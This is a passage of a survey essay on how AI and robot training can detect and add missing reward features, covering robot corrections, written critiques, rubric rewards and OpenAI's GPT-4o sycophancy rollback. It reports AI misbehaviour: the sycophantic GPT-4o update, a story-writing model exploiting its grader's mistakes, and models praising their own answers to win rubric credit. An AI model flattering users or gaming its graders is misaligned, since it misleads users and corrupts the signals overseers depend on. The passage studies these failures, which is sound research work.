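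The spacecraft records show the limits of working things out in advance. A spacecraft has to know its position, so coping with debris was scope-determined, yet nobody had prepared for it. Berry and colleagues accept that their procedure doesn't guarantee a complete list and still takes skill and luck. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* gives a rough idea of how often foresight fails. She reviewed 55 software incidents from 1962 to 2023, mostly in aerospace, and judged that additional code could have averted 40% of them. She classed 16% of the incidents as unknown unknowns, which nobody could have discovered beforehand with reasonable effort. Both figures rest on hindsight judgments about incidents serious enough to be documented. Prokop questions how testers who check only the requirements could find missing code, and recommends tests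 with unusual inputs and conditions close to real flight.

### Who reads the reports

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory records in-flight anomalies on a form called an Incident/Surprise/Anomaly report. As Lutz and Mikulski explain, an operator fills in the first part whenever the system behaves unexpectedly, without having to show that anything is broken. An analyst investigates and completes the second part, and the third records what engineers did about it. The form also captures near misses. In six cases, a safe mode or another automatic defense had protected the spacecraft, and the analysis still led to a new software requirement.

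Brüel & Kjær also accepted reports from many kinds of people, but it did not fix most of the usability problems because staff did not consider them "errors". For AI training, the equivalent of the full process would be a place where raters and users can describe anything odd in their own words, and someone who investigates the reports and has the authority to add a feature, neither of which an approve-or-disapprove button provides.

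Even a good reporting system misses things, because it depends on people noticing them and taking the trouble to report them. A user who enjoys flattery, or who assumes that a meter can't be used on a ladder, will report nothing. Reports also help only if later teams can find them. One of the test reports that Lutz and Mikulski read described its finding as a "rediscovery".

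## How can a learning system notice that a feature is missing and be taught it?

Anomaly reports depend on people noticing something odd and writing it down. A robot arm can get a similar signal when people push it, by checking whether any reward it can represent would explain the pushes. If none does, the robot can at least avoid learning the wrong thing from them, and it can ask for a different kind of teaching.

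### Measuring how well a reward explains a push

Reward-learning algorithms usually assume that people choose better paths more often, but not always. Bobu and colleagues (2020) make the probability of a path proportional to e^(β θ·φ), where θ·φ is the path's reward. When β is 0, people choose at random, and the higher it is, the more reliably they pick the better path. For two paths and a β of 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry rule.

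Most algorithms fix β in advance, but this one estimates it along with the weights. If some set of weights fits what the person did, β comes out high for those weights. If β comes out low for every set of weights, the person seems to be acting almost at random whichever reward the robot considers, so the reward may lack a feature. (The overall size of the weights has to stay fixed, because doubling them and halving β gives the same predictions.)

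When a person demonstrates a whole task, a computer can afterwards try many combinations of weights and β. That takes too long while somebody is pushing the arm, so for corrections the researchers use a shortcut. They compare the person's push, u, with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows about, u*:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here ‖u‖² is the squared strength of the push, k is the number of directions a person can push in, and λ measures how much people mind the effort. The formula gives the β that makes the push most probable, if that probability is proportional to β^(k/2) · e^(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

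Suppose the robot's only feature is height above the table, people can push down or sideways, and λ is 1. Only the downward part of a push changes the height, so the sideways part looks like wasted effort.

| Push | ‖u‖² | ‖u*‖² | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the table: 3 down, 0.5 sideways | 9.25 | 9 | 4 |
| Away from the laptop: 0.5 down, 3 sideways | 9.25 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Toward the table, but carelessly: 3 down, 3 sideways | 18 | 9 | 0.11 |

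The robot then scales its learning to match. In terms of reward, the rule is

new weights = old weights + α · p · (features of the pushed path − features of the planned path)

where α is the usual size of a learning step and p is the probability that the known features explain the push. A standard algorithm in effect sets p to 1. If it would raise the weight on table height by 0.5 after the second push, a robot with a p of 0.1 would raise it by only 0.05.

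To learn how β̂ relates to p, the researchers asked 12 people to correct one specified quality of a real robot arm's movement, then calculated β̂ both with and without that feature in the robot's feature set. β̂ was significantly higher with the feature included. When the feature was missing, pushes meant to correct it mostly gave values near zero, but they still changed the values of the known features enough to mislead a standard algorithm.

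Another 12 people then taught the arm to carry a cup closer to the table or to hold it upright. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β brought its behavior significantly closer to the target than a fixed β did, and participants reported less unintended learning. When the robot had the feature, the two methods performed about equally well. Estimating β therefore protected the weights with little loss in performance, but it did not teach the robot what people wanted. A robot that only ignores pushes it cannot explain will keep making the same mistake, such as carrying coffee over a laptop.

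### Carelessness, coincidence and bad measures

The last two pushes in the table have the same β̂, although one person cares about a laptop and the other is just clumsy. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

The robot can also make the opposite mistake and fail to notice that a feature is missing. In a separate test, 12 people demonstrated how to carry a cup while keeping it away from their own bodies, a feature the robot lacked. From one starting position, the robot correctly had low confidence in every explanation. From another, some of the paths also happened to stay clear of a laptop, which it did have a feature for, and it confidently concluded that those people were protecting the laptop. This is omitted-variable bias again, and checking the robot's confidence would not reveal it.

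A badly measured feature can also make a sensible demonstration look poor. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the cup's height at every point on the path, so the best score came from lowering the cup immediately and sliding it just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, so single demonstrations looked poor. When all 12 were combined, the robot correctly inferred that people cared about keeping the cup close to the table.

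More feedback can therefore help the robot detect that a feature is missing, although it cannot supply the feature. The feedback has to be varied, because a hundred demonstrations from the position where avoiding the person also means avoiding the laptop would only make the robot more confident in its mistake.

### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method in which the robot asks its owner for help when β̂ falls below a threshold, meaning that it cannot explain a push. The owner then leads the arm away from the laptop several times. Each movement is a *feature trace*, which runs from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak, here where the owner is comfortable with the distance. Traces work best when they cover varied positions, for example by starting at different heights.

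The person does not have to give any position a number or put the feature into words, so someone who cannot say how close is too close may still be able to show it. The algorithm assumes only that the feature gets weaker along a trace, so every earlier position should have a higher value than every later one. A trace with 31 recorded positions gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs, and ten such traces give 4,650.

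A neural network, φ, learns to assign each position a feature value that fits these pairs. The Bradley–Terry rule gives P(s ≻ s′), the probability that position s has a higher value than position s′, using feature values in place of answers' scores.

The training loss has two parts:

L = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′) − λ Σ [log P(s ~ s′ in one order) + log P(s ~ s′ in the other order)]

The first sum covers the ordered pairs. If the network gives the earlier position a value of 2 and the later one 1, P is 73% and the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If it has them the wrong way round, the pair adds 1.31. The second sum covers pairs of positions that should have equal values, namely the starts of any two traces or the ends of any two. For these pairs, the network calculates P with each position first in turn, and the loss is smallest when both probabilities are 50%. Without this part, each trace could run downhill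 correctly while starting at a different height. (This λ sets the balance between the two parts and has nothing to do with effort. People can also tell the robot that a trace starts or ends partway through the range.)

Once the trained network is on the list of features, the ordinary update can use the original push to set its weight.

Traces also cover positions that good demonstrations avoid. Someone showing the robot how to deliver coffee will not carry it over the keyboard, so a network trained only on demonstrations has to extrapolate how bad that would be. A demonstration also mixes what matters with how much it matters, as Bobu and colleagues (2022) point out, whereas traces teach what matters separately.

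### How well can people teach?

The researchers first taught a real robot arm six features themselves. Four traces were enough for simple features, such as height above the table. The network needed more traces for a more complex feature, which penalized passing between two objects, and learned only its general shape. The network also learned poorly when its inputs included both positions and rotations, because the two were correlated in the traces. The reported results use one or the other, so someone had to know whether the missing feature depended on position or rotation.

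They then removed one feature at a time from a robot's reward and compared two ways to compensate for the missing feature. One method learned from up to ten traces and a correction. The other trained a neural reward on up to ten full demonstrations, and this reward could also use the remaining known features. Rewards learned from traces were closer to the true reward across 10,000 test positions, however many examples each method had. Adding traces improved the results, but adding demonstrations did not consistently help.

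These teachers were experts, so 12 people who had never used the method also tried it, dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. After practicing on one feature, each gave ten traces for each of three others: height above the table, nearness to a laptop and nearness to a person. The features they taught were far better than untrained networks and not significantly worse than the experts' (p = 0.096), though 12 people are too few to show that the two groups were equally good. People who taught better features were also more confident, before seeing the results, that the robot had learned correctly. This would be useful in practice, where there is no true feature to check against.

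With one feature missing, the novices' traces still produced better rewards than expert demonstrations on a real arm, but the traces gave no reliable advantage when the robot had to learn every feature from scratch. Bobu and colleagues suspect that the awkward simulator partly explains this result. Errors in several features may also have added up. In both cases an expert supplied the corrections or demonstrations that set the weights, so no novice taught a complete reward.

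A more important limit is that the experimenters told participants which features to teach and showed them pictures of the practice feature. The study shows that people can teach a feature someone has described to them, but not that they can find one for themselves. Bobu and colleagues argue that a person who has just corrected a robot presumably knows what was wrong. That seems reasonable when the problem involves a laptop, but less so when someone pushes the arm away because its movement feels unpleasant. The researchers mention comfort as a feature people might not know how to teach.

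### Letting a language model propose the feature

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, gave the job of naming the feature to a language model, GPT-4o. Their system, ALGAE, begins with one feature, distance to the goal, and a few human demonstrations. It then repeats four steps:

1. Find the weights that best explain the demonstrations, and work out the robot's best path under the resulting reward.
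2. Show the language model this path beside a demonstration, along with the features already on the list, and ask for one new feature that explains why the demonstration is better.
3. Ask the model for code that calculates the feature, and add it to the list.
4. Relearn the weights and check whether the new best path is close enough to the demonstration. If it isn't, go round again.

The table gives results for a simulated arm carrying coffee, with one feature missing at a time and the goal in a new place. A score of 1 means the best possible path under the true reward, and 0 means the worst.

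| Method | Laptop | Table height | Upright cup | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Language model lists all the features at once | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Language model lists features and sets weights | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Reward learned directly from raw positions | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Random path | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

The clearest gain is for the laptop. The other gains are less certain because each score averages only three runs, with standard errors of up to 0.17. For the person, ALGAE did no better than a language model working without demonstrations. ALGAE scored 0.99 or 1.00 in three simple grid worlds. It also improved over successive rounds when two features were missing, and it beat the language model alone on three tasks with a real four-legged robot in cluttered rooms. There, the language model alone tended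 to include the robot's position relative to every object in sight, and the contrast with a demonstration helped pick out the object that mattered.

Two details weaken this as evidence of discovery. First, the prompt for the coffee task listed only two objects, the laptop and the person, gave the height of the tabletop, described the cup as fragile and likely to slip, and suggested thinking about the arm's position and orientation. Together, these clues pointed to all four missing features. Second, the check in step 4 compared the two paths on the true features, including the missing one, so a designer who could run it would already know what was missing. Peng and colleagues suggest that in real use a person could judge whether the robot was behaving as desired, but they did not test this.

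They also acknowledge that ALGAE works only when the language model's predictions match what the person wants. The model might easily predict that coffee should stay away from a laptop, but it would be less likely to predict that the owner wants the cup kept away from one corner of the desk because a cat sleeps there, particularly if the cat is away when the robot takes its readings.

### Asking about features that earlier lessons left unclear

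More recent work has made the robot's questions more precise, but only for features already on its list. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person whose demonstrations pass a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been focused on keeping a cup upright.

The model gives each feature its own β, which multiplies that feature's weight. A weight of 3 with a β of 0 and a weight of 0 with a β of 1 both come to 0, so the robot cannot tell from the demonstrations whether the person overlooked the feature or didn't care about it. The robot looks for features that vary more across the demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. A language model helps rule out irrelevant features, such as distance from an apple. The robot then says which feature it is unsure about and asks for more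 demonstrations with that feature in mind.

In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations that followed such an explanation improved the learned reward by an average of 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and demonstrations given after people saw what the robot had learned lowered it by 0.016. Some of the difference may come from the learning algorithm, which gave extra weight to a feature only when the robot had named it. The participants also knew all four goals of the task from the start, so the explanation reminded them of a feature rather than revealing a new one.

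*Asking Smarter Questions* replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons between two paths. The robot keeps what it has learned about well-taught features, discards its estimates for the unclear ones, and picks pairs of paths that differ in those unclear features. In simulation, results after five questions were 13% better than with a standard method of choosing questions. In a study with 12 people, telling participants which feature to focus on improved the learned reward further and made the questions easier to answer.

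However, the robot cannot learn how to balance a feature against the others from answers about that feature alone. In simulations with one unclear feature, the benefit of focused answers faded after the first few questions. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance all the features.

### Who notices, who names and who teaches

| Method | Who notices the gap | Who identifies the feature | What people supply |
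|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence estimate alone | The robot, after a push | Nobody | Corrections |
| Feature traces | The robot, after a push | The person, without needing words | Traces and a correction |
| ALGAE | A check against demonstrations | A language model | Demonstrations |
| Targeted explanations and questions | The robot, from variation in demonstrations | The robot, from a list it already has | More demonstrations, or choices between paths |

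A robot can also learn a reward without a list of features. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* trains a neural reward to score the movements people show the robot above slightly altered versions of them. This lets people teach tasks that the designers never planned for. But nobody has to identify a new feature, so the designers don't get one they could inspect or reuse on another robot.

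All these methods rely on the person's behavior to show that something is wrong. The owner has to push the arm away from the laptop, or take a detour around it when demonstrating. The hot cup marking a shelf's varnish will not prompt a push, because nobody has noticed the damage. The robot's inputs also have to contain the relevant information. In the experiments with feature traces, the inputs were the positions of joints and objects and the rotation of the robot's hand. Traces could teach such a robot to avoid a shelf, but not to avoid it only when the cup is hot.

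### What would change for text?

Editing a chatbot's answer is something like pushing a robot arm. Suppose the reward includes only accuracy and detail, and a user deletes an opening compliment. The deletion changes neither feature, so the smallest edit with the same effect on them is no edit, and the two features can't explain why the user bothered. A developer could collect edits like this as possible signs of a missing feature. Many would just reflect habit or fix punctuation, like a clumsy push on the arm. Finding the smallest equivalent edit would also be harder than finding the smallest equivalent push, since rewording a sentence can change many qualities at once.

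The check would also rarely help with a large neural reward model, which can fit almost any single edit.

As a counterpart to a feature trace, somebody could write ten versions of an answer, ordered from most to least flattering, which would give 45 ordered pairs. If the less flattering versions also got shorter, the network might learn length instead, so the writer would have to vary length and subject independently of flattery, much as the robot's teacher starts from different heights. Assuming that all traces share the same start and end values would be less safe than for the robot, because the most flattering reply to a question about tax may be much less flattering than the most flattering reply to a poem.

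A language model could write the versions far more cheaply than a person, but its output would then determine what counts as flattery. The robot's owner, by contrast, decides where each trace ends, which shows the robot how far is far enough. Users could provide the same information by marking the point in each series where the praise stops bothering them.

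## Does written critique add new features to AI training?

When a user deletes a compliment from a chatbot's answer, developers have to guess why unless the user explains the edit in a written comment, or *critique*. Critiques let people mention qualities that rating forms don't cover, so they seem an obvious source of missing features. Whether a critique adds a feature depends on how developers use it, and most developers have used critiques for something else.

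### What can happen to a comment

Suppose a student asks a chatbot whether an essay's argument works. The chatbot spends a paragraph praising the essay as insightful, then makes two useful points about the evidence. The student comments, "I asked if the argument works, and it told me I was brilliant." The chatbot's reward has two criteria, accuracy and detail.

The developers could use the comment to *repair* the answer. They have a language model rewrite it without the compliment, then train the chatbot on the new version. Thousands of these repairs might well make the chatbot less flattering. But the reward still doesn't measure flattery, so further training on that reward could bring the compliments back, and the developers would have no measurement to detect this.

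Developers could also use the comment to reweight their existing criteria. A reviewer who has to file it under accuracy or detail might choose detail, because the praise took up room that the student wanted for criticism. If reviewers file enough comments under detail, the developers will conclude that users want more of it and raise its weight. The chatbot then writes longer criticism but still includes the compliment.

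Or somebody could notice that neither criterion fits and write a *new criterion*, such as "praises the user's work only when it gives a reason". Only this use of the comment adds a feature, and it applies to every answer, including answers to people who never complained. The developers still have to choose a weight and decide what to do about users who want encouragement.

### Rewriting answers

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, used written critiques to revise summaries. A language model summarized 5,000 Reddit posts, and annotators described the most important shortcoming of each summary in their own words. The model then wrote five new versions of each summary using the annotator's comment and picked the one that best addressed the comment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen versions.

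After this training, GPT-3's summaries beat human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 22.5% for the model that wrote the original summaries and 28.9% for GPT-3 fine-tuned on human-written summaries. The gap between 28.9% and 31.3% is small enough that chance might explain it. Ordinary comparisons raised the rate further, to 50.8%, when a reward model trained on the annotators' choices picked the best of 64 summaries from the newly trained model.

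The comments carried information. The chosen rewrites addressed the annotator's main point 57.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% when the model rewrote a summary without seeing the comment. An annotator took about three minutes to write a comment and about one minute to compare two summaries.

Scheurer and colleagues also sorted the comments by subject. About 77% concerned coverage, meaning what the summary left out, 16% concerned accuracy and 5% concerned coherence. Only 2%, or roughly 100 comments, fell under "other". That share may understate how often people raised something unexpected, because the other categories are broad. A complaint that a summary left out how upset the writer was would count as coverage, although a designer might never have thought of emotional tone. The instructions also named the categories and asked for only one shortcoming, which may have steered people toward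 familiar complaints, much as sample objectives seemed to narrow the lists written by Bond and colleagues' students.

The model uses each of the 100 comments only to rewrite one summary, and the method has no step in which someone looks for what the comments have in common. Unusual comments may even make the method work less well. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), which tested an earlier version, reported good results from 100 samples with feedback the researchers wrote themselves. With 100 comments from hired annotators, the later version produced worse summaries than the model that had written the originals. Scheurer and colleagues think this may be because their own comments often spelled out what the new summary should include, while the annotators' comments were more varied. Varied comments are harder to use for rewriting a summary, but a designer looking for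 missing features would want them.

Researchers still use written feedback to correct a model's attempts. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to guide and improve those attempts during training. For open-ended chat, a language model also writes five to ten grading criteria for each request, but it derives them from the request rather than from the feedback.

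### Models that help people find flaws

Other researchers have trained models to write the critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to critique summaries of one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game. People looking for flaws in a summary saw eight critiques from the model and could adopt, edit or ignore them.

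With the model's critiques, people found about 50% more flaws. They criticized 78% of the model's summaries, up from 54%, and gave the summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, down from 5.6. People might have accepted the critiques without checking them, so Saunders and colleagues also asked some writers to hide a flaw in a summary. People found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them.

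These extra flaws were mostly of known kinds. People filed each flaw under coverage, accuracy, coherence or "other", and the largest increases were in coverage and in minor flaws. The model had also learned to write critiques from the same group of people, so its critiques probably pointed out things that they or their colleagues already looked for. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that their models could recognize a poor answer without stating its flaws in a critique, and they saw no clear trend of larger models closing this gap.

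OpenAI later applied the idea to computer code with a model called CriticGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. Contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, partly on whether they caught the bug, and the researchers trained CriticGPT on these ratings. On code where ChatGPT had made the mistakes itself, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time, but the models also reported more bugs that did not exist. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model alone, but more than people working without it.

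Critics trained without the inserted bugs were much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to check against. This is discouraging for anyone who wants critics to discover missing features, because the method worked best when somebody had chosen the flaw in advance.

One result comes closer to discovering new features. The researchers ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the critique revealed a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second contractors rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's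 effect, because the 24% covers only answers where it had reported a problem. And since contractors lowered their ratings on the usual scale, the result shows that the first contractor had missed problems, not that the scale lacked a criterion.

### Critique against written principles

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a training method that needs no human labels of harmful answers. The designers write a short list of principles, called a constitution. A language model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using these principles. In later training, a model uses principles to judge which of two answers is better.

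This process can't add a principle. If nothing on the list concerns flattery, the model may not criticize a response that tells the student the essay is brilliant. A broad principle about honesty might cover the worst flattery without mentioning it, but only if the model interprets that flattery as dishonest.

Once somebody has thought of a new criterion, however, the designers can add it by editing a written list instead of collecting a new set of human labels. The paper also argues that developers can't avoid choosing some principles, even if they leave them hidden. A written list at least lets an outsider check whether flattery is on it.

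### Learning criteria from comments

Several methods from 2026 also use critiques to improve the reward model itself. A reward model that writes a judgment before choosing between two answers can choose correctly for a bad reason. For example, a person might prefer the second answer because the first was flattering, while the model prefers it because it was shorter. Ordinary training would reward the model equally for either reason.

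*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for giving the same reasons as a person, as well as for predicting the person's choice. A language model extracts the main arguments from the human critique and the model's critique, then measures their overlap with an F1 score. This score is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's points that the person also made and the share of the person's points that the model found. Suppose the person objected to flattery and to a missing counterargument, while the model mentioned the missing counterargument, a weak conclusion and the length. One of the model's three points matches one of the person's two, so the score is 0.4. If the model had also mentioned flattery, it would have scored 0.67. Two small language models trained this way consistently predicted people's choices better than when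 trained on the choices alone.

The method could teach a neural reward model to detect flattery when comparisons alone leave the reason for a preference unclear. That goes beyond reweighting existing features, but it doesn't give developers a written criterion to read. The method also needs a human critique for each comparison, which most preference data lacks. *EnGRICH* (2026) addresses this with a second model that learns criteria from the human critiques and applies them to comparisons without critiques. The reward model improved on seven benchmarks, but this doesn't show that the criteria were new, because a model can also improve by applying familiar criteria more reliably.

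Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, produce criteria that people can read. They start with documents on which reviewers have commented passage by passage, and then repeat these steps:

1. A language model writes a rubric, a list of criteria, that might explain the comments.
2. Using the rubric, a model predicts what the reviewer wrote about each passage and records which criteria it relied on.
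3. Another model scores each prediction from 0 to 10 against the real comment and explains the mismatch.
4. The first model revises the rubric. It can add a criterion for a concern that the rubric missed, split one that is too broad, or merge duplicates.

The clearest example of comments becoming new criteria is a rubric for reviews of research proposals, which grew from five items to nine. The original items included missing citations and overly broad research questions. The four additions covered misplaced content, unclear wording, literature reviews that list papers without comparing them, and things worth praising.

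The results are less impressive for comments written by real people. Two of the nine tasks used human comments, and for the other seven, a language model wrote the comments from an existing rubric, so there was certain to be a rubric to recover.

| Source of comments | No rubric | First rubric | Final rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on research proposals | 3.00 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| People, on essays | 7.98 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
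| A language model, average of seven tasks | 2.16 | 4.31 | 4.60 |

For the research proposals, the total gain is smaller than the variation between runs without a rubric. In all three rows, at least half of the gain comes from the first rubric, before any revision. Yoshida and colleagues also compared their rubrics with the original ones in six of the model-written tasks. Revision improved coverage of the original criteria by an average of 1.17 points out of 10, but more than half of the total improvement came from one health task. Language models did all the scoring.

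The new items were also new only to the rubric. Any supervisor knows that a literature review should compare papers, as did the reviewer who commented on it. The method can add criteria that reviewers apply but nobody has written down, as long as some reviewer mentions them. The researchers did not train a model against the finished rubrics to test whether the new criteria would work as a reward.

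### Grading changes the criteria

These methods assume that the person writing the comments has fairly stable criteria. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found otherwise in a study of nine people who build products with language models. A model had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, and participants had up to 40 minutes to create automatic checks for its answers. They used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to grade some answers as good or bad, and writes checks that agree with those grades.

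People needed criteria to grade the answers, but grading also changed their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

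Hashtags caused similar trouble. One participant noticed that the model sometimes copied "#Nike" and sometimes wrote "Nike", and began to wonder whether the second was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Two others had a rule against hashtags, but one wanted no mention of Nike in the answer, while the other only wanted the symbol removed. EvalGen gave both the same check for the "#" character, which suited only the second.

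Some of this drift is discovery, but some may be people getting used to a model's mistakes. The participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule might have realized it was too strict, or they might have lowered their standards to match what the model could do. One participant did the opposite, twice giving a bad grade to an answer that did not seem bad in order to be consistent with earlier grades.

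The study had only nine volunteers, each taking part for less than an hour, so it can't show how common criteria drift is. The volunteers' criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because the criteria changed in response to the particular answers people saw, and a new model would produce different answers. They compare the volunteers with teachers who revise a grading rubric after seeing students' common errors, then regrade earlier work. EvalGen made revising criteria unnecessarily hard, because anyone who thought of a new criterion had to finish the process and start again. A participant who had skipped straight to choosing criteria said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

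### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which ChatGPT then used, but withdrew the update within days because it was too *sycophantic*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses this word for models that single-mindedly pursue human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

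The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably increased the sycophancy because they can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

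Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including most of those that concerned behavior. A small number of users tried it, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. But OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk with each new model, which it informally calls a "vibe check". Some said that this one "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about changes in its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the vibe check did not explicitly test for it, and none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured it.

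OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against a vague objection, and it decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call". The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

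OpenAI then responded in roughly all three of the ways a comment can be handled. The new instructions were a quick repair. Its promise to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction was closer to reweighting. It also began adding sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations, which is a new criterion, at least for deciding whether to launch a model. Problems with a model's behavior can now block a launch even when user trials look good and the only evidence of a problem is someone's description. OpenAI also planned an optional early test for users who want to give direct feedback.

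OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery, so nobody had to discover that it was bad. If the company's early assessment is right, the reward could already take sycophancy into account to some extent, and the fault in training was closer to a wrong weight than a missing feature. But OpenAI had no measurement of sycophancy that somebody could have looked up, and found to have risen, after testers said the model seemed "slightly off". The testers' remarks were not part of the results, so they could influence the decision only if somebody trusted them over the ratings. Brüel & Kjær's team had likewise ignored or forgotten requirements that somebody had already recognized.

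### Who reads the comments?

In requirements engineering, it is usually someone's job to read what users say and turn it into requirements. Analysts at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory have a similar job with anomaly reports. In most of the AI training methods described here, a language model reads each comment alongside the answer it concerns, and nobody is responsible for noticing when 12 comments on 12 different answers all object to flattery. Yoshida and colleagues' method does analyze comments together, but a person would still have to decide whether to add a proposed criterion to a reward.

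A score makes such patterns even harder to see. Suppose 100 people ask about their essays and all receive flattering answers. Eighty-five press thumbs-up and 15 press thumbs-down, for an approval rate of 85%. If 12 of the 15 had written that they wanted criticism instead of praise, an analyst would have good reason to investigate flattery. But a thumbs-down counts the same whether the complaint is about flattery or a wrong date, and the 85 approvals outweigh all 15 complaints.

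Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, provide some evidence of how much a score leaves out. They trained a small model to write short stories and another to plan experiments in AI alignment research. A stronger model stood in for a human expert, writing a detailed assessment of each piece of work it graded and then giving it a score. Since using the expert to grade everything would be expensive, a weaker model did most of the grading and learned from the expert's occasional assessments.

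When the weaker grader for the stories learned from the full text of the expert's assessments, training recovered about 80% of the improvement that constant expert grading would have produced, with up to 20 times fewer expert assessments. When the grader learned only from the expert's scores, the story-writer soon began to exploit the grader's mistakes, which raised the grader's scores but not the expert's. This doesn't prove that the text contained criteria the scores didn't reflect, because a page of reasoning gives a model far more to learn from than a single number, even if both reflect the same criteria.

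Condensing the text into a rubric also lost much of the benefit. A strong model read ten stories with their assessments and wrote grading instructions for the weaker model. This recovered at most 35% of the possible improvement, and new rubrics in later rounds added little. For the experiment plans, rubrics did no better than simply asking the model to grade the work. Ye and Benton suspect that changing a grader's instructions becomes less effective once training has exploited the grader's weaknesses, so the rubrics may not be at fault. Developers may still have to choose between a grader that learns from the full text, which performs better, and a list of criteria, which they can inspect.

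People can be wrong about why they dislike something, and their written comments can be too vague to turn into criteria. An analyst who heard that a product felt "slightly off" would ask for an example. OpenAI's testers could have compared the old and new models' answers to the same questions and described what had changed. Most training data offers no way to ask commenters what they meant.

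## Can new criteria be added while a model is being trained?

A written comment can lead to a new criterion, but several training methods from 2025 and 2026 don't need comments. In these methods, a language model compares answers during training and writes criteria for qualities that the existing rubric doesn't cover. This can happen at every training step, but usually no person decides whether the new criteria matter.

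### How a rubric becomes a reward

A training rubric usually applies to a single prompt. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should contain and negative for something it should avoid. A language model called the *grader* gives each criterion a 1 if the answer matches its description and a 0 if it doesn't. Then

reward = (sum of the weights of the matched criteria) / (sum of all the positive weights)

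Suppose a rubric for a chemistry question gives 5 points for the right product, 3 for identifying hazards and −2 for using an expensive catalyst. A plan scores (5 − 2)/8, or 0.375, if it gets the product right but ignores the hazards and uses the catalyst. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early version of this approach, a language model writes the criteria from a reference answer and labels them essential, important, optional or pitfalls. The rubric stays the same throughout training.

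The training algorithm samples several answers to a prompt and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. A criterion that every answer meets raises all the rewards equally, so it has no effect on training. As the model improves, more criteria stop having an effect, a problem that *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls saturation.

### Self-praise

Training against a fixed rubric can also produce flaws that were rare when the rubric was written, so its author had little reason to forbid them. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that models started to praise their own answers. A model might write "The following advice is the most relevant", and the grader would often treat the claim as true.

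*OPD Before RL* (2026) measured self-praise in a model trained on science questions. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for claims about their own correctness or compliance with the rubric. When the researchers regraded those answers and told the grader to give no credit for claims alone, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The search flagged only 1.7% of answers from a model prepared differently before reinforcement learning.

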